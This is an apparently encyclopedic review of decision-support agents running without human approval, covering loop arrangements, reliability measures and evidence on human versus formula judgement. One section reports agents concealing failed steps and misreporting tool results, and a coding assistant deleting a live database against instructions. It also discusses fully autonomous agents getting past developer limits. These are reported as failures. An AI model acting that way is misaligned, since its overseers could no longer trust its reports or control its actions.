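# Decision-Support Agents Without a Human in the Loop: Reliability, Oversight and the Place of Human Judgement

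## What decision-support agents do, and what it means to leave people out

A decision support system is software that gathers information, analyses it and proposes choices to someone who has to decide. A factory planner might use one to compare production schedules, or a doctor to list the diagnoses that fit a set of symptoms. In both cases, the person makes the decision. A decision-support agent is a program, inside such a system or in place of it, that carries out cognitive steps, such as working out what the data imply or ranking the options, without a person directing each one. Some agents also make the decision and carry it out.

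### From reports for managers to programs that act

Power, Heavin and Keenan (2019), in *Decision Systems Redux*, trace sixty years of computers in management and find two lines of work: decision automation, in which a program makes a routine choice by itself, and decision support, in which it helps a person who still makes the choice. In an early decision-support experiment in 1966 and 1967, Michael Scott Morton had marketing and production managers plan the output of laundry equipment with a screen, a light pen and a modem link to two mainframes. The term "decision support system" first appeared in a 1971 article by Scott Morton and Anthony Gorry, who meant it for decisions that a fixed procedure cannot fully settle.

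Stafford Beer, a pioneer of management cybernetics, wrote in 1966 that computers would replace managers only in the functions managers could spell out, and that the number of these functions was growing all the time.

Clyde Holsapple and Andrew Whinston probably coined the phrase "intelligent decision support system" in the late 1970s, for decision support that relies heavily on artificial intelligence. In 1981 they and Robert Bonczek published a theoretical framework that included expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules and apply them to new cases. Expert systems became practical products in the 1980s. They could match specialists on well-understood problems, such as diagnosing a common disease, but did poorly in unfamiliar situations.

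An expert system typically waits for a question. A software agent can keep running in the background and start work when it detects a change. Bui and Lee (1999), in *An agent-based framework for building decision support systems*, proposed building the whole system out of such agents. Hess, Rees and Rakes, in *Using autonomous software agents to create the next generation of decision support*, added several types of agent to an existing design. A Virginia Tech study, *A Study of Autonomous Agents in Decision Support Systems*, describes adding agents to the usual planning tool of the time, which answered "what if" questions by letting a manager change a number and see the effect. With agents, the tool would monitor the company's goals in real time and draft plans for meeting them.

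A decision-support agent can leave the final decision to its user. *Interacting with Intelligent Agents* (Liu, 2010) describes a shopping agent that searches online stores, collects recommendations, negotiates the price and then brings the best offer to its owner for approval. Removing the approval step would require little change, since the agent already does everything else.

### Three kinds of automated inference

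Automated inference means drawing conclusions by machine. There are three main ways to do it, and they tend to go wrong differently.

The oldest kind of decision-support agent follows written rules, such as reordering when stock falls below eight days' sales. Power and colleagues explain that an expert system keeps its rules apart from the rest of the program, so the same software can serve a bank or a hospital once an expert has supplied the rules. Anyone who can read the rules can see why the system reached its conclusion. But the system can fail in cases nobody wrote a rule for. If a supplier's drivers go on strike, the eight-day rule no longer works, yet the system keeps giving the same answer with no sign that anything is wrong.

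A machine-learning program derives its own decision rule instead of using an expert's. It searches past records for patterns that separate good outcomes from bad ones, and uses them to decide, for example, which customers should get a discount or which card payments look fraudulent. Its output is usually a score or a probability. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) warns that if the records are biased, inaccurate or unrepresentative, the model's decisions may unintentionally discriminate against people. A model can also become less accurate through distribution shift, when new cases stop resembling the ones it learned from. In both situations it still returns a normal-looking number, so nobody can spot the failure from one output.

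A language-model agent is also built around a learned model, one trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The software around the model sets the agent apart. The model writes a plan, calls a tool such as a database or a payment service, reads the result, and writes the next step, repeating this until the task is done. This lets the agent take on jobs for which nobody has written rules or collected records, but it can also fail in many more ways.

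*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists several kinds of failure. Language models state invented facts as if they were true. Agents call tools that do not exist, call real tools with the wrong settings, or misreport what a tool returned. Their final reports sometimes conceal that a step failed. Agents also take actions nobody wanted. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

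Agents are less reliable on long tasks because a mistake at one step feeds into the next. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. It would then complete a 50-step task correctly only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Real agents correct some of their own mistakes, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate of how often they succeed.

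In practice the three kinds mix. A language-model agent may call a learned model for a sales forecast and follow a written rule that caps its spending. Someone looking for the cause of a bad order would then have to check all three.

### Four functions and one warehouse

Whether a decision is automated is usually a matter of degree. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide decision-making into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each one separately, anywhere from not at all to completely.

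For example, an agent might keep a warehouse stocked with bicycle parts. It acquires information by reading the stock count, the sales records and the suppliers' price lists, and finds 320 brake cables on the shelf. It then analyses this information. The warehouse sells 40 cables a day, so the stock will last eight days, and the usual supplier needs seven days to deliver. Next it chooses between suppliers. The usual one charges €1.10 a cable, while a faster one delivers in two days and charges €1.40. The usual supplier can deliver before the stock runs out, so the agent decides to order 1,200 cables from it for €1,320. Finally, it acts by sending the purchase order.

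Scott Morton's managers had help with the first two functions and did the last two themselves. A system that recommends an order takes on the third. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) similarly separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution in today's agents. The distinction matters in practice because a mistake in the warehouse costs no money until the purchase order goes out, though it may waste somebody's time.

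### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role by its place relative to a "loop". The simplest way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what happens if no person acts.

A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. An order for brake cables, for example, waits in a queue until the warehouse's buyer approves it. If the buyer is away for two days, the delivery arrives on day nine and the shelf is empty for a day.

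With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. It sends the order and alerts the buyer, who then has, say, two hours to cancel before the supplier ships.

With a human out of the loop, the order also goes out, and no person sees it before it takes effect. The buyer may find it in an audit at the end of the month.

Suppose a clerk types 32 instead of 320 into the stock count. The agent calculates that the cables will run out within a day and picks the fast supplier, spending an extra €360 unnecessarily. A buyer in the loop has a chance to notice the error before the company spends any money. A buyer on the loop has the same chance, but only for two hours and only if they read the alert. The month-end audit comes too late to stop this order, but it may lead the company to require a second stock count before any express purchase. Whether buyers do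 notice such errors is an empirical question, and the answer is less obvious than it seems.

Definitions of "out of the loop" vary. Singapore's PDPC uses a strict one, under which the system has full control and nobody can override it. *Avatar Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for long-lived personal agents, uses a looser one, under which people still audit decisions afterwards, settle disputes and update the agent's policy. The looser definition fits real deployments better, including the example in PDPC's own framework. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It took people out of the loop for individual trips because it judged that no person could review allocations at that speed and that a poor match seldom endangers anyone, but it still reviews the model's performance.

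One system can also use different arrangements for different actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) examines a public collection of instructions written to let programming agents run by themselves. Of these, 36% include human approval, mostly for actions that would destroy something, touch a live system, spend money or reach the outside world. Programmers may be unusually willing to go without approval, since they can undo much of what an agent does to their code. Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expect a move to a human on the loop as confidence grows.

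Some researchers would rather drop the "loop" vocabulary. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace it to early work on remotely operated machines, where signals ran from sensors to a controller and back out to motors, and a person could literally be part of the circuit. They argue that a system that scores loan applications has no such circuit, and that saying it has a "human in the loop" can make it sound safe without explaining what the human does. Mitchell and colleagues find that the phrase has absorbed several older meanings: the operator who prevents harm, from aviation; the officer who authorises an action, from autonomous weapons; and, from machine learning, the person whose feedback trains the model, who might never see a live decision.

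The complaint is fair of loose usage, but it applies less to definitions that specify who must act, and when, for a decision to take effect. Wilson and colleagues themselves treat that as a proper design question, though they point out that it omits a good deal, such as what the person can see.

### What reliability consists of

Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct results across cases, repeated runs and changing conditions. It has several parts, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

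Accuracy, the more familiar measure, is the share of cases a system gets right. Rabanser and colleagues separate it from "reliability", their term for a set of other properties drawn from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to certify machines before anyone may depend on them. Anyone deciding whether to let an agent act alone needs to consider both accuracy and reliability.

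Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate. To measure it, the researchers group an agent's decisions by confidence, compare the average confidence in each group with the share that turned out right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. The score is 1 minus that average. Say the warehouse agent places 60 orders at 90% confidence and 48 prove right, which is 80%. It places another 40 at 60% confidence and 24 prove right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0, the weighted average is 0.06, and the score is 0.94.

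An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still be useless for picking out the bad orders. An agent that reports 80% confidence every time, and is right 80% of the time, is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which fifth of its orders to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often a success has a higher confidence score than a failure.

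Consistency measures how similar an agent's outcomes are across repeated runs of the same task. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a consistency score is of little use without a measure of accuracy.

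Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions change. The researchers divide accuracy after a disturbance by accuracy before it and cap the result at 1, so an agent that drops from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. Their disturbances include broken tools, reformatted data and reworded instructions. Most of the models they tested stayed accurate despite the technical faults, but many did worse when the same request was worded differently.

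They ran these measurements on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using general research tasks and simulated customer service. Calibration improved noticeably over that time, but consistency stayed low, and overall reliability rose only a little while accuracy rose faster. The customer-service test had just 26 usable tasks, so small differences between models probably mean nothing, but reliability lagged behind accuracy for all three companies whose models they tested. How much this matters depends on whether a person checks the agent's work. In their view, an agent that succeeds nine times in ten and fails unpredictably the tenth time may be a good assistant and still be unfit to run unattended.

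A success rate also doesn't show which kind of mistake an agent makes. It can raise a false alarm, by acting when there was no need, or miss, by failing to act when there was. Suppose the warehouse agent goes through 1,000 products in a week, 50 of which will run out unless somebody reorders them.

| | Would run out | Would not run out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders | 40 (correct) | 95 (false alarms) | 135 |
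| Agent does not order | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The agent is right in 895 cases, an accuracy of 89.5%. A program that never ordered anything would be right in 950 cases, an accuracy of 95%, but it would let all 50 products run out. If a miss costs €400 in lost sales and a false alarm costs €20 in storage, the agent's mistakes cost €5,900 and the idle program's cost €20,000, so the agent is much better to own despite its lower accuracy.

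Designers can usually trade false alarms against misses by changing how much evidence the system needs before it acts. Someone has to choose that setting, even when nobody will see the individual decisions. PDPC reports that Suade, whose software helps banks comply with regulation, normally tunes its model to err towards false alarms rather than misses. When asked, some of its users wanted the reverse, so Suade keeps a person on hand to adjust the setting.

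Counts like these still treat every miss as equal, though some are far worse than others. Rabanser and colleagues leave the severity of harm out of their overall score because an average could hide one catastrophe among 99 uneventful runs.

People can accept these definitions and still disagree about when to leave a person out. Some hold that certain decisions need a person who can weigh the particular case and answer for the result, however well the software performs. Others would let the system decide alone wherever it does better than people, since a reviewer then adds delay and new mistakes. A third group wants the system to decide the cases it handles well and pass the rest to a person. Some critics think human reviewers miss too many errors to be relied on, so safety has to come from somewhere else.

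## The case for leaving the decision to a person

People who hold this position argue that some decisions include work that no calculation can do, and that a person should make those decisions with the computer's help. Few of them deny that computers calculate better than managers or doctors. The idea is as old as decision support, and one of its clearest statements comes from the two researchers who named the field.

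### Structured and unstructured decisions

Gorry and Scott Morton (1971), in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*, sort decisions by how much of the process a written procedure can handle. They adopt the economist Herbert Simon's division of a decision into three phases: noticing a problem, working out possible solutions, and choosing one. A decision is structured if a written procedure can handle all three phases, unstructured if it can handle none of them, and semi-structured otherwise.

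Reordering brake cables is a structured decision if demand, delivery times and costs are predictable. A rule determines when stock is low, and a standard formula gives the order size that minimises the combined cost of ordering and storage. The formula is √(2*DS*/*H*), where *D* is yearly demand, *S* is the cost of placing an order and *H* is the cost of storing one item for a year. If demand is 14,400 cables a year, each order costs €10 and storing a cable for a year costs €0.20, the best order size is 1,200 cables. The buyer has nothing left to judge, and Gorry and Scott Morton were content to leave the decision to the computer.

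In planning a new product or buying another company, a person has to define the problem and supply the judgement, so the computer can do little more than provide data and display it well. In semi-structured decisions, the person and the computer can divide the phases of the work. If a problem is hard to spot but easy to solve, a person can search for it with the computer's help and leave the rest to the computer.

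How structured a decision is has little to do with how important it is. An oil company's choice between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines is strategic and expensive, but the authors call it structured because the economics largely settle it. They call the daily scheduling of jobs in a workshop unstructured because nobody had a good model of it. So they did not simply divide decisions between people and machines by importance.

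Gorry and Scott Morton also saw the main objection to their own scheme, which is that a decision may look unstructured only because nobody understands it yet. They wrote that the line between structured and unstructured decisions "is moving down over time". Reordering stock had once taken a skilled and well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did better, on average, than most people for standard items. This didn't worry them, because they expected every solved problem to be replaced by ten more for managers to work on. That may reassure managers about their jobs, but it gives no reason to keep a person on a particular decision once a formula makes it better.

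*An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, supports the framework's claim that different types of system need different information. Testing of the framework has not covered whether unstructured decisions turn out better with a person in charge.

### Models a manager can understand

Managers hardly ever used the mathematical models that researchers built for them, a problem John Little set out to fix in *Models and Managers* (1970). He proposed a "decision calculus", a set of numerical procedures that process data and the manager's own judgements to help with a decision. He said it should be simple to understand, and robust, meaning that it is hard to get an absurd answer out of it. It should be easy to control, so that the manager knows which inputs would produce a given output, and easy to communicate with, so that the manager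 can change those inputs quickly and follow the result. It should also adapt to new information and cover everything important, even where the only available figure is somebody's estimate.

In *Management Misinformation Systems*, Russell Ackoff, another management scientist, had already criticised designers for five common assumptions that lead to bad systems. One was that a manager needs to know only how to use an information system, not how it works.

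Understanding matters even when the answers are good, partly because people who will be held responsible for a decision may refuse to act on advice they can't follow. *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (Little, 2004) quotes an email from Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and retail. Fisher wrote that most of his failures came from giving managers sophisticated black-box models, because they would not carry out recommendations they didn't understand. He found that simple, transparent models worked better every time.

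But Fisher had also built systems with no manager in charge of each decision. One planned delivery routes overnight, and another set reorder points for millions of combinations of shop and product. These needed a very accurate model and a period of validation, after which they could run as black boxes. His experience therefore supports Little's requirements where a manager is making the decision, but it doesn't show whether a manager should make it.

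Models built partly on managers' estimates have not always improved their decisions. Little counts two field experiments and one laboratory study in which they did. In two other sets of laboratory experiments, people using such a model made worse decisions on average.

In *The Legacy of John Little for Marketing Science*, Feinberg, Hauser and colleagues (2025) think Little's principles apply to language models too. A language-model agent would meet some of these principles more easily than others. Anyone can ask it a question in plain words, but the user usually can't tell why it chose one supplier, or what change in the input would have reversed the choice.

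### People know things the system was never given

In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg, which the formula leaves out, can confidently predict that he will stay at home. Similarly, a buyer who has heard that a supplier's drivers are on strike should overrule an agent that still predicts delivery in seven days.

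This is a good argument when the extra fact is reliable and clearly matters. But according to the encyclopaedia article *Paul Meehl*, Meehl thought that mental health professionals rarely have evidence as clear as a broken leg, and so can rarely justify setting aside a valid formula. CogSci Summaries reports that he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust later accepted that a clinician who spots a rare fact may beat the formula, but found that clinicians left to themselves "identify too many 'exceptions'". Clinicians were more accurate overall when they stuck to the formula, which fits the wider record of statistical prediction.

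For example, suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no predictions right. A clinician correctly overrules it in 20 cases because of a fact the formula doesn't include, such as a broken leg, which raises the total to 820. But the clinician also mistakes 100 ordinary cases for exceptions, and the formula was right in 80 of them. Reversing those 100 predictions loses 80 correct answers and gains 20, so the total falls to 760. The formula alone would have done better, even though the clinician had real knowledge that it lacked in 20 cases.

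*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) reports the best-known test in business. It uses more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. At each company, software first forecast demand, and planners could then adjust the forecast to allow for circumstances the software had missed. The researchers compared both versions with what customers bought.

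In three of the four companies, the planners' changes improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to bring larger improvements, while small ones often made the forecast worse. Upward changes were much less likely to improve the forecast than downward ones, and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests a bias towards optimism.

The likely explanation is that a planner who changes a forecast a lot usually has a reason, such as a large order about to be cancelled, while one who changes it slightly may just be tinkering. This is an inference, since the size of a change is only a rough sign of what the planner knew. The planners also chose which forecasts to change, so we can't tell from the result how well they would have done on the others. Still, it gives limited support to the broken-leg argument. People can add something when they have specific news, but a habit of adjusting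 everything wastes some of the benefit.

The main reply is to give the system the missing information. Bucklin, Lehmann and Little (1998), in *From Decision Support to Decision Automation*, accept that managers sometimes have information a model lacks. They cite Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch's finding that, in certain settings, an equal mix of manager and model beat either alone. But they think the manager's knowledge should go into the model where it can, and that the manager is then at a disadvantage because the model can take in more data and applies it the same way every time.

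In this paper, Little departs less than it may seem from his earlier view that managers should understand and control their models. Feinberg and colleagues say that he accepted managers' estimates only because he had nothing better, and was delighted when supermarket barcode data began to replace them.

The reply is stronger when there are many decisions to make. Bucklin and colleagues give the example of the juice company Ocean Spray, whose managers made decisions about 15,914 items in 429 areas. That is up to 6.8 million combinations, and nobody can have private knowledge about more than a tiny share of them.

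Adding information doesn't fully solve the problem. A company can add strikes to its model after the first strike, but the next surprise may be something else. Bucklin and colleagues expected nearly full automation for established products in stable markets, but very little for truly new products in turbulent markets, where past data are a poor guide.

### Some goals take shape during the decision

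The second argument would hold even if the system had every relevant fact. A program needs a goal to choose by, and people often haven't settled on one when they start making a decision.

Suppose the owner of the bicycle-parts warehouse is wondering whether to stock batteries for electric bikes. At first the owner wants to know whether the batteries would make a profit. Then the owner learns that they need fireproof storage, and that several repair shops would rather buy everything from one supplier. By now the owner is deciding whether the business should try to carry everything or stay small and simple. An agent told at the outset to maximise profit would have answered the original question, which the owner no longer thinks is the right one.

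Gorry and Scott Morton describe unstructured problems similarly. People may be unsure how to define the problem and may disagree about how to judge a solution. The phases of the decision also overlap, since working out the options can reveal a new problem to investigate. Often the only model of the decision is in the manager's head, and nobody has yet put it into words.

If a goal is unstated, someone should put it into words. Fisher found that people who had used a simple model for a while sometimes came to a more precise idea of what they wanted, and could then move to automatic optimisation. On this view, a person is needed while the goal is forming but may not be needed for later decisions made under it. Leaving a goal unstated can also hide confusion about what it should be. Bucklin and colleagues observe that marketing managers often pursue sales or market share and pay less attention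 to profit. Anyone building an automated system would have to resolve that confusion first.

This seems right for repeated decisions, but it is less convincing for a merger or a new line of business, which a company may face once in ten years. By the time someone has stated the goal precisely enough for a program to use, they may have made most of the decision. Circumstances can also change what a company wants, so someone has to keep checking whether last year's goal still makes sense.

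### Somebody has to answer for the decision

The third argument is that when a decision harms someone, there should be a person who can explain it and face the consequences. The person affected should also be able to put their case to a human with the power to change the outcome. This argument doesn't depend on people being more accurate, so evidence that a system makes fewer mistakes can't refute it.

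*An Expanded Framework for Governing Autonomous Clinical Systems*, an essay in *Becker's Hospital Review*, argues that some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI systems become. A medical student with perfect exam results still can't practise alone, because the profession also requires years of supervised work. A qualified doctor who harms a patient can face a lawsuit, a disciplinary hearing, a hospital review and, in extreme cases, prosecution. These all require an identifiable person, so an AI system that can pass the exams still can't be struck off or stand trial.

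When an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient may know a fact that should change the decision but that the form had no room for. Or they may accept the facts and argue that the rule is unfair to someone in their position. More data won't settle that argument. A person has to listen to the patient's reasons and have the authority to make an exception.

One reply is that an organisation can be held responsible for a decision that no person approved. A hospital can pay damages for a faulty machine, and an insurer for faulty software. Requiring a signature may make matters worse if the blame falls on a reviewer who had little chance of catching the error. Another reply is that people can have a right of appeal to a human even if a human does not make every first decision.

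Both replies have merit, but an appeal comes after the decision and helps only those who make one. That may be good enough for a late delivery of brake cables, but much less so for a patient whose condition worsens while the appeal is pending. The argument from answerability therefore strongly supports human approval where a wrong decision does serious harm before anyone can reverse it. Elsewhere, it mostly supports giving clear reasons, naming a person in charge and providing an appeal that works.

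### What American doctors are asking for

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest professional body for doctors in the United States, adopted a version of this position in June 2026. *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (Physicians Practice, 2026) reported the vote on 10 June. In its summary, the AMA says AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker", with physicians overseeing its use in patient care.

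The AMA's policies are strictest about insurance. It opposes using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI in place of a physician's review when an insurer decides what to cover. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will press for laws that make insurers tell both doctor and patient the clinical logic behind a refusal, the evidence used and the version history of the tool. The AMA also wants an audit at least once a year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change materially.

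These demands follow from the argument about answerability, because a patient can't contest a refusal without knowing the reasons for it. They also reflect physicians' concerns. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* cites a 2025 AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were alarmed by insurers' growing use of AI to approve or refuse treatment in advance.

The wording is less strict for diagnosis, prescribing and the management of care. As Henry reports, autonomous tools should work within a physician-led team, "at the direction of the treating physician", and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. A doctor could arguably direct such a tool without approving each action. Delegates also asked the AMA to study how regulators might license AI that performs clinical work by itself, so it has not ruled out other ways of holding such systems to account.

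The AMA represents doctors whose work these systems might replace, so it has an interest in the answer. That is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere, though not to dismiss its arguments. Its policies are advocacy positions and do not bind insurers or hospitals unless lawmakers or regulators adopt them.

### An argument against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, go further and oppose building one class of system at all. The four researchers, all at the AI company Hugging Face, begin with a scale of five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model picks between paths that a programmer has written, and at the third it chooses which tool to use and with what settings. At the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. At all four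 of these levels, people still determine which functions exist. At the fifth, the agent writes new code and runs it, and they say that control has passed to the system.

Next they take 14 values that appear in research and marketing about agents, including accuracy, privacy, safety and efficiency, and ask what happens to each as autonomy rises. Some benefits grow, because an agent that needs less guidance can help with more tasks and an accurate one can save more time. But errors also compound over more steps, and an agent with access to more systems can do more damage if it goes wrong or somebody hijacks it.

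The step from the fourth level to the fifth matters most because developers lose control over what code the agent can use. Up to the fourth level, they can block a dangerous action in advance, for example by cutting off communication with outsiders. At the fifth, the agent writes its own code and may find a route that nobody thought to block. The paper finds many foreseeable harms in giving up this last piece of control and no clear benefit, and concludes that developers should build semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control, not fully autonomous ones.

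They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when American warning computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is powerful, but we can't judge from a single case how often human checks succeed. It also suggests that having a second source of information helped, as well as having a person there to check it.

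The paper acknowledges the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could help to correct human error and irrationality, or to solve problems such as climate change and hunger. It replies that people should keep some control even over an AI with general human abilities. An objection that is harder to answer is that the paper lists benefits and risks from the literature without measuring how likely or how large they are, so its finding of "no clear benefit" is a judgement based only on that list. Its analysis also has usefulness rising with each level of autonomy, so it is odd that the step to full autonomy should add so little.

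They also define full autonomy in two different ways, as creating and running new code and as doing so "beyond predefined constraints". Programming agents now routinely write and run code, often in a closed test environment with fixed limits. All of them would be fully autonomous under the first definition, but only those that can get past the limits would be under the second. The warehouse agent would count as semi-autonomous under either, even if it sent every purchase order without a buyer seeing it, because people decided in advance what it is able to do.

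## The case for letting the system decide alone

A company might let the warehouse agent send purchase orders by itself because a bad order for brake cables is cheap to correct. Supporters of automated decisions go further, arguing that where a system decides better than people do, a person who can overrule it will mostly make the results worse, even when the stakes are high. Their evidence comes from seventy years of studies comparing experts with formulas, and from newer studies of judges and managers who saw a system's advice and could reject it.

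### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl compared two ways of predicting how someone will turn out, such as how well a student will do in graduate school. An expert can study the facts and form an overall judgement, or a formula can combine the facts in a fixed way. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. In every one, the formula did at least as well as the experts.

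Dawes, Faust and Meehl reached the same conclusion in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), by which time there were nearly 100 studies comparing the two methods. They said a fair comparison requires that the clinician and the formula have the same information, and that the formula be tested on new cases, because it will always look more accurate than it is on the records used to build it.

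*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on how the researchers counted, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The rest were close to ties, which is still a good result for a method that costs almost nothing to run.

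Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains the pattern by arguing that experts are good at knowing which facts to look for but bad at combining them. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, recorded what they saw, and rated how severe each case was. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival once a formula combined them.

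People also weigh the same facts differently from one day to the next, perhaps because of the case they saw just before. To measure how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, researchers can fit a formula to one expert's past judgements, without using any real outcomes, and then test the expert and the formula on the same cases. When psychology students at the University of Illinois tried to predict other students' first-year grades from ten measures, every one of them was less accurate than the formula fitted to their own judgements. The same was true of 26 of 29 clinical psychologists who were trying to tell neurosis from psychosis. The usual explanation is that the formula keeps the expert's general policy and applies it the same way every time.

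### Even crude weights do well

Most of the formulas in these studies are linear models, which put each fact on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. Dawes calls a model "proper" if its weights are chosen to fit past outcomes as closely as possible, and "improper" if the weights are set any other way. The simplest improper model gives every fact the same weight.

Suppose one applicant to graduate school has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Suppose also that test scores average 650 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 50, and grades average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below on grades, for a total of 1.0. The second is 0.6 above on the test and 1 above on grades, for a total of 1.6, and so ranks higher.

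Dawes and Bernard Corrigan compared several kinds of weights, including ones that were random except that each fact had to count in the right direction, so that good grades could never hurt an applicant. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

| What they predicted | People | Formula imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
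|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by Oregon faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Models with random weights did about as well as the models that imitated the experts, or better. This weakens the idea that the imitations work because they capture the experts' skill at weighing facts. The experts knew whether each fact counted for or against an outcome, but their sense of how much each one mattered added little or nothing.

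Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows. Fitting needs roughly 15 to 20 cases for each fact in the formula, and with fewer it picks up chance patterns in the records. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten measures, or nine students per measure. Fitted weights did better in the first row, which had 861 patients and 11 scores.

Crude weights work because changing the weights usually changes the ranking less than one would expect. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two unrelated facts on the same scale. One formula counts *Y* double (*X* + 2*Y*) and another counts *X* double (2*X* + *Y*). Their results have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. If *X* and *Y* have a correlation of 0.5, as grades and test scores might, the correlation between the results rises to 0.93.

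Some formulas that outperform human judges still predict poorly. A dean wrote to Dawes that a correlation with later ratings of 0.4 for the formula, against 0.2 for the admissions committee, was no reason to switch, since "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in those ratings and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable. He is right that the formula is better, but if neither method predicts much about a person, an organisation might also ask whether it should base the decision on a prediction.

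The record also does not show that software in general predicts well. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, uses more than 130 variables, yet according to *Psychological AI* it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. A particular system therefore has to outperform people in its own test before anyone can cite Meehl in its favour.

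### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Most of these early contests took place on paper. Later researchers studied decisions with real consequences, starting with bail. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, relying heavily on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) trained an algorithm to make that prediction and simulated the effect of courts following it. In the simulations, courts could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. The algorithm could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

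These simulations have to deal with the selective-labels problem: researchers see outcomes only for the people somebody chose to release. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and jails the other 300. Researchers can find out which of the 700 missed a court date or committed another crime, but not what the 300 would have done. If an algorithm would have released 100 of those 300, researchers can't directly score those decisions. The 100 might not have behaved like released defendants with similar files, because the judge may have jailed them for something that wasn't in the file, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

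Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. One of their methods starts with the people whom lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known. The algorithm jails the riskiest of them until its jailing rate matches that of a stricter judge, and the researchers compare the crime that remains under each. This avoids guessing about people whom nobody released. Researchers who study automated decisions are still working on this problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, welcomes newer statistical methods for it and points out that the data come from the decision process that the system is supposed to improve.

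### Judges who overrule the algorithm

An algorithm that outperforms judges working alone may not outperform judges who can see its advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who could see such advice. Each judge received a report that scored the defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. Judges were free to ignore the recommendation and often did.

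A judge might overrule the algorithm simply because they prefer to release more people or fewer. To separate that preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, the comparison group is the 70% whom the algorithm ranks as lowest risk. If 18% of the defendants the judge releases miss court or are arrested again, compared with 15% of the algorithm's group, the judge's discretion has added 3 percentage points to that rate.

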